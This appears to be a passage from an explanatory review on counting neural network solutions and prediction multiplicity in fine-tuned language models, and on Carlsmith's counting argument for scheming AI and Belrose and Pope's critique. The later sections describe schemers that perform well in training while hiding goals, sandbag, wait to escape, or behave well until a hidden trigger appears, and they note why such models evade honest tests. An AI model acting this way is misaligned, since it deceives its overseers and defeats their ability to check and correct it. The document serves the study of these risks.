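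Suppose one combination contains 1,000 times as many networks as another. At first the walk spends far more time in the larger group, so its estimate keeps growing, and the rule in step 2 rejects moves into it more and more often. The visits even out once the larger group's estimate is about 1,000 times the smaller one's, which is the correct ratio.

The researchers used two collections of small pictures, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten categories. To save time, they restricted the walk to networks that made at most five mistakes on the training pictures and whose test accuracy was in the range where most solutions lay. Some runs still took over 600 hours. The table shows the base network's test accuracy. The "typical random solution" is the accuracy that the largest number of perfectly fitting networks have.

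| Pictures | Training examples | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On digits, gradient descent was about 30 percentage points more accurate than the typical random solution with 30 examples, and 13.5 points more accurate with 600. Pakman and colleagues also tested a wider network and a deeper one, and the gap shrank with more examples in every case. They conclude that gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions matters most when data are scarce, and that volume becomes more important as the data grow. This would explain why Peleg and Hein, who used few examples, and Yang and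 colleagues, who used many, got opposite results.

Most of the decline happened between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, the gap grew in four of the twelve comparisons, though accuracy varied enough between training runs that some of these increases may be due to chance. Gradient descent still led by 5 to 14 points with 600 examples, so the experiment does not show that the gap eventually disappears.

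The gap in percentage points can also shrink because both accuracies are rising towards 100%. With 30 training examples, the typical random solution on digits made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the base network trained by gradient descent. With 600, it made 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, which supports the paper's conclusion.

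Ordinary gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step, was nearly always at least as accurate as the stochastic version. So the advantage of gradient descent over random solutions can't come from the randomness of small batches.

Pakman and colleagues chose binary weights to make the counting possible, and they warn that their networks differ from the usual ones, which have continuous weights. The networks are also tiny by current standards. Their version of the hypothesis differs from the one Scherlis and Belrose discuss, because it concerns how accurate the typical perfectly fitting network is on new cases and doesn't compare the solutions themselves. Even if the accuracy gap closed completely, gradient descent and random sampling might still produce different kinds of networks.

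## Counting distinct solutions in AI systems

Researchers have measured how often equally accurate versions of a language model disagree, and how often one model changes its answer when the question is reworded. Nobody can count a language model's solutions the way Pakman and colleagues counted networks whose weights can each take only two values.

### Conflicting answers from language models

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned T0, a language model from the BigScience project, to classify the rows of a table. They turned each row into sentences of the form "The age is 42" and trained the model on a small number of labelled rows. For each data set and number of labelled rows, they made 40 versions with different random seeds and used a tolerance of two percentage points.

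One study counted a case as conflicted if any two models disagreed about it. The share of conflicted cases equals ambiguity whenever the baseline is one of the models, because if two models disagree, at least one of them must disagree with the baseline. This share ranged from 6% to 29% across six data sets, and the table shows three of those data sets.

| Data set | Labelled rows | Average accuracy | Ambiguity | Two models disagree |
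|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 64 | 71% | 18% | 6% |
| | 512 | 72% | 23% | 7% |
| Heart | 64 | 78% | 6% | 2% |
| | 512 | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| Car | 64 | 81% | 19% | 6% |
| | 512 | 94% | 8% | 2% |

More training data didn't reliably reduce disagreement between the models. On the Heart data, ambiguity tripled even though accuracy rose. On the Car data, ambiguity fell by more than half, but those models reached 94% accuracy, which left few cases where they could disagree.

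Hamman and colleagues also fine-tuned models on artificial data with only two features, so they could plot each model's prediction at every point. The plots had patches of the wrong class in the middle of regions where a model should have been confident, and the patches moved when they changed the random seed. Hamman and colleagues suspect that this happens because language models are built to capture the structure of language, but they didn't test that explanation.

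A single model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether other versions would agree with it. Hamman and colleagues propose a score that, like the one by Banerjee and colleagues, measures how much a prediction moves when the input changes slightly. On census income data, the score's correlation with the disagreement among 100 fine-tuned models was 0.96, compared with 0.61 for confidence. Computing it took about 24 minutes, including training one model, while fine-tuning and running all 100 took over nine hours. On German Credit, the score did no better than confidence. It also can't show how many groups the models fall into, because it is computed from only one of them.

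A language model can give conflicting answers without any retraining. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied only the *prompt*, the text the model receives. They tested 16 models on eight sets of factual questions. Depending on the set, they shuffled the answer options, shuffled the worked examples before the question, or paraphrased the text. Ambiguity here is the share of questions that one model answers differently under different prompts.

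The table compares two models on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

| Model | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% | 39.3% | 17.1% |

On the medical questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across prompts was less than half a percentage point. Yet reordering the options changed Llama2's answers on about twice as many questions as it did the other model's. In one example about a pregnant woman, Llama3-8B-Instruct repeatedly chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order. Llama3-8B, a related model, made the same mistake with one prompt and chose other answers with others.

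Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi found that four common methods for detecting false answers mostly pick up the difference between stable and unstable answers. The methods' average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only six.

These results concern one model under many prompts, so they don't measure a Rashomon set of trained models, but they do affect comparisons between trained models. Suppose two fine-tuned copies disagree on 20% of questions, and each copy changes its own answer on 18% when the options are reordered. Most of the disagreement may then come from questions that neither copy answers consistently. A researcher could ask each question in several ways and compare the copies' most common answers.

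### Four choices behind any count

In their review of multiplicity, Ganesh and colleagues add a second threshold alongside the tolerance. Two equally good models exhibit multiplicity only if they also differ by more than a set amount in some other respect. Of the 24 measures the review lists, only the Rashomon ratio is meant to measure the size of the Rashomon set, and it gives a fraction rather than a count of distinct solutions.

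To count distinct solutions, a researcher has to decide what qualifies as equally good. For a language model, this means choosing the tests as well as the tolerance, because a model can be within the tolerance on one test and far outside it on another.

The researcher also has to choose which inputs to compare the models on. In the earlier example with cows and camels, networks that use the animal's shape and networks that use the background would agree about ordinary photographs, so a count based on those photographs would treat them as one solution. Adding photographs of cows on sand would raise the count to two, because the networks would disagree about them.

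The number of distinct solutions also depends on how different two models must be to count as separate. If one conflicting answer is enough, nearly every training run will count as a new solution, but if the models must disagree on half of all inputs, most sets of accurate models will contain only one solution.

Finally, a researcher must choose how to weight the solutions. They can count each kind once, or weight it by its volume or by how often training produces it. As the previous section showed, these choices can give very different results.

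### Packing numbers, clusters and an effective number

Three tools from other fields could turn these choices into a number. Each has an established use, but using them to count neural network solutions is best regarded as a proposal.

| Tool | Established use | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Packing number | Measuring the size of sets of functions in mathematics | A lower limit on how many clearly different solutions exist |
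| Clustering | Grouping similar items in statistics | Sorting training runs into kinds of solution |
| Effective number | Measuring the diversity of species in ecology | Showing how evenly training spreads over those kinds |

All three can start from the share of inputs on which two models disagree, which researchers already measure. This share serves as the distance between the models. The *packing number* for a threshold δ is the largest number of models that can be picked from a set so that every two are more than δ apart. In the example with 100 cases, any two of the four best linear classifiers are 50% apart, so their packing number is 4 for thresholds below 50% and 1 for thresholds of 50% or more.

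For trained networks, a researcher can go through the runs one at a time and keep a network only if it is more than δ from every network kept so far. The number kept is a lower bound on the number of distinct solutions, because a different order might yield more and the Rashomon set may contain solutions that none of the runs reached.

A threshold also groups together some of the artificial models that each make an exception for one person. With 1,000 cases, any two of these models disagree on only 0.2% of cases, so they count as one solution under a 1% threshold. But if the tolerance is one percentage point, the Rashomon set of a very flexible class also contains models that each reverse ten predictions. If a hundred of these models each reverse the predictions for a different ten people, any two disagree on 2% of cases, and they count as 100 solutions. For flexible models, it therefore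 makes more sense to count only the models that training produces.

A packing number counts a solution that appeared once the same as one that appeared in half of all runs. Clustering preserves how often each solution appeared. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of runs and groups runs that are close together. The result depends on the grouping rule. Suppose runs A and B are 4% apart, B and C are 4% apart, and A and C are 8% apart. With a threshold of 5%, a rule that links each run to any close neighbour puts all three in one group. A rule that requires every pair in a group to be close gives two groups.

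The choice of rule matters less if there is a clear gap in the distances between runs. If runs in the same group are never more than 3% apart and runs in different groups are always at least 15% apart, both rules find the same groups for every threshold between those values. If the distances are spread evenly from 1% to 20%, the number of groups depends mostly on the threshold, so the researcher should report that number for a range of thresholds.

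Groups of unequal size can be summarised with an *effective number*:

effective number = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of runs in group k. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy in natural units. Three groups of equal size give exactly 3. If 20 runs fall into groups of 12, 5 and 3, the shares are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the entropy is 0.94, and the effective number is about 2.6. Groups of 18, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because nearly every run leads to the same kind of solution.

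The choice of weights can change the effective number as much as the choice of groups. For the three kinds of network in the cow and camel example, weighting by how often training produces each kind gives an effective number of 2.1, weighting by volume gives 2.7, and weighting by the number of separate solutions gives 1.3.

Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate. With 12 of them in the largest group, that group's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A kind of solution that never appears in 20 runs could still have a probability of up to about 14% per run (at 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

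Most repeated runs of large language models would have to start from the same pretrained model, because training one from scratch many times is too expensive. Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned 40 versions this way, so their results show how much models vary because of fine-tuning, but not how much they would vary if pretraining were repeated too. A larger model does not necessarily have more solutions, since the larger medical-image networks disagreed less on the tasks where they were more accurate.

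### Carlsmith's counting argument

A counting argument infers that training will probably produce a certain kind of model because most well-performing models are of that kind. The best-known example concerns *scheming*, which Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines as performing well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, either for the AI itself or for other AIs.

Carlsmith lists three requirements. The AI must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the *episode*, the period over which training pushes it to get results. And it must aim for high reward because it expects this to bring power that serves its long-term goals. He thinks some advanced systems are likely to meet the first requirement, but he is much less sure of the other two.

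His strict counting argument, as quoted in the essay by Belrose and Pope that criticises it, runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. In this sense, there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that get high reward.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

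An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and one whose goal is to make as many staples as possible could both decide to answer their trainers' questions well while they wait for a chance to pursue those goals. A model that answers well without such a plan has to have a goal close to what the training rewards.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and get high reward, so the possibility that training produces a schemer deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids them. He concedes that this argument isn't especially principled.

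### The objection that a count needs a measure

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. They use an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function that gets the 992 examples right can give any answer to every other problem, so the number of such functions has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them are useless on new problems. If training picked one at random, the network would solve about one new problem in 20,000. But such networks do generalise to new problems.

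Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the useless functions. Goldstein's group trained poisoned networks like the one in the previous section. These had nearly perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a two-way test where guessing gets 50%. An ordinary network scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope locate the mistake in the step from "more" to "more likely". This step relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The trouble is that the answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle, and then draw a random straight line between two points on the circle. The chance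 that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one draws it:

- If both endpoints are random, the chance is 1/3.
- If one picks a random point on a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle, the chance is 1/2.
- If one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over something different. Someone counting AI systems could likewise spread it evenly over goals, functions or network weights, and has to justify the choice.

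The philosopher Michael Huemer applies the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining an outcome. Belrose and Pope consider whether this could justify assigning equal probability to an AI's possible goals. It could if the AI had a separate slot for its goal that controlled everything else. They doubt that training would produce such a design, and they think that describing an AI's goals is mostly a way of summarising its behaviour. Carlsmith also thinks a clean separation between goals and abilities is unlikely, though he thinks AI systems may still make and carry out plans.

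Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1%. Their objection to counting doesn't support a figure that low, because refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is very unlikely. They also briefly offer some separate evidence, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could succeed.

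### Replies to the objection

One commenter on the essay replied that the parallel argument should count settings of the weights rather than functions, because training searches over weights. Simple functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than complicated ones do. The experiment by Pakman and colleagues supports this. The typical network that fitted their 600 digits got 75% of new ones right, while the typical function that fits them would get about 10% right. Counting weight settings therefore gives a much better prediction than counting functions. This defends counting as a method, but it supports the argument for scheming only if schemers also take up a large share of the possible weights, which nobody has measured.

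Carlsmith answers with an analogy. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it is reasonable to give a good deal of weight to his having eaten at a Chinese one. If we then learn that he spent another day playing golf, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, we have learned little about where he ate. Similarly, we can't conclude that training avoids schemers just because it avoids overfitting. To draw that conclusion, Belrose and Pope would need to identify a property that training favours and schemers lack.

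Generalising well can't be that property, because a schemer that wants to look good would also do well on new test cases. Simplicity is another candidate, but some commenters think it favours schemers, since a short description could leave the goal to chance, whereas a helpful model needs a description of helpfulness. However, a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to behave and when to act, and Carlsmith thinks this matters more. His best guess is that a direct comparison of finished models favours non-schemers. If a schemer did arise, he thinks the most likely reason would be that training found a suitable goal early and got stuck with it. A count of finished models can't capture that route, because it depends on the order in which training builds a model's abilities and goals.

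Another reply is that the choice of measure hardly matters, because goals compatible with human survival would be a tiny fraction under almost any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* answers that this repeats the problem by counting measures instead of goals. It compares the reply to counting all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Most such animals might have no legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The post still accepts that counting provides some evidence, though less the further the count is from how training works. That seems fairer than saying it provides none, but it leaves open how much weight a count deserves when nobody knows how to connect it with training.

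### Which premises experiments could test

Both versions of the argument assume that training leaves open what a model will do in other conditions. Experiments can show this for particular models, as D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests did. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an example from Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level. Those levels were equally compatible with the rules "go right" and "go to the coin", and the agent learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there.

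However, moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted the new levels, but the agent learned the intended one. Evidence that the data allow many behaviours is therefore weak evidence about which one training will produce.

Premises 1 and 2 are harder to test because they compare numbers of goals, while distances between models measure differences in behaviour. Suppose 12 of 20 runs produce honest models and the other eight produce schemers, each with a different secret goal. If all 20 models give the same answers on every test, the distances between them are zero and the effective number is 1, even though the schemers have eight different goals and the other models are honest.

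Carlsmith describes a related problem for a schemer, a model that does well in training for the sake of a later plan. The content of the schemer's goal no longer affects what it does in training, so training could shift the goal from paperclips to staples without any loss of reward. If the model foresaw this, scheming would look less effective for protecting its goal, and premise 2 would cover fewer goals than it seems to.

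Premise 2 also assumes that schemers perform as well as other models. Carlsmith notes that a schemer might lose some reward by hiding its abilities on a task where people can check the result. Researchers could partly test the assumption by training a model to have a hidden goal and seeing whether its loss stays within the tolerance. This would resemble Goldstein's work on networks that fail on new data. If the loss stays within the tolerance, the Rashomon set contains such a model. That wouldn't show that ordinary training would find it, just as the existence of Goldstein's networks didn't mean that ordinary training produced them.

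The step from premise 3 to the conclusion concerns weights, and the tools are more useful here. Repeated training estimates how often each kind of solution appears, and volume estimates can show whether the most common kinds are also the largest. Neither result would fully explain the pattern. Carlsmith points out that runs with different seeds could differ even if training worked like a random draw from the networks that fit the data. Such differences therefore don't show that the path of training matters.

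All of this requires a way to tell which runs produced schemers. Carlsmith discusses "honest tests", which give a model a real opportunity to get what it wants by revealing its goals. These tests should work on a model that only wants reward during the episode, because the tester can offer it reward. They are less reliable for a schemer, because the tester doesn't know what the schemer wants and the schemer may expect to gain more by waiting. Tricking a schemer into believing it could escape may also fail if it recognises the trick.

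Paul Christiano describes an extreme case in which an AI behaves well until its input contains the factors of a particular huge number that people are nowhere near able to factor. On every input that testers can produce, this AI behaves exactly like one that always behaves well. Any count based on test behaviour would group the two together, however many runs it included.

Telling a schemer from other models would require evidence from inside the network, and Carlsmith's report assumes no strong tools for this exist. Volume estimates are a partial exception. Scherlis and Belrose used them to tell a poisoned image classifier from an ordinary one, but the poisoned classifier generalised badly and had no hidden plan. A small neighbourhood around a language model would be a reason to examine it more closely, though it wouldn't show that the model is a schemer.
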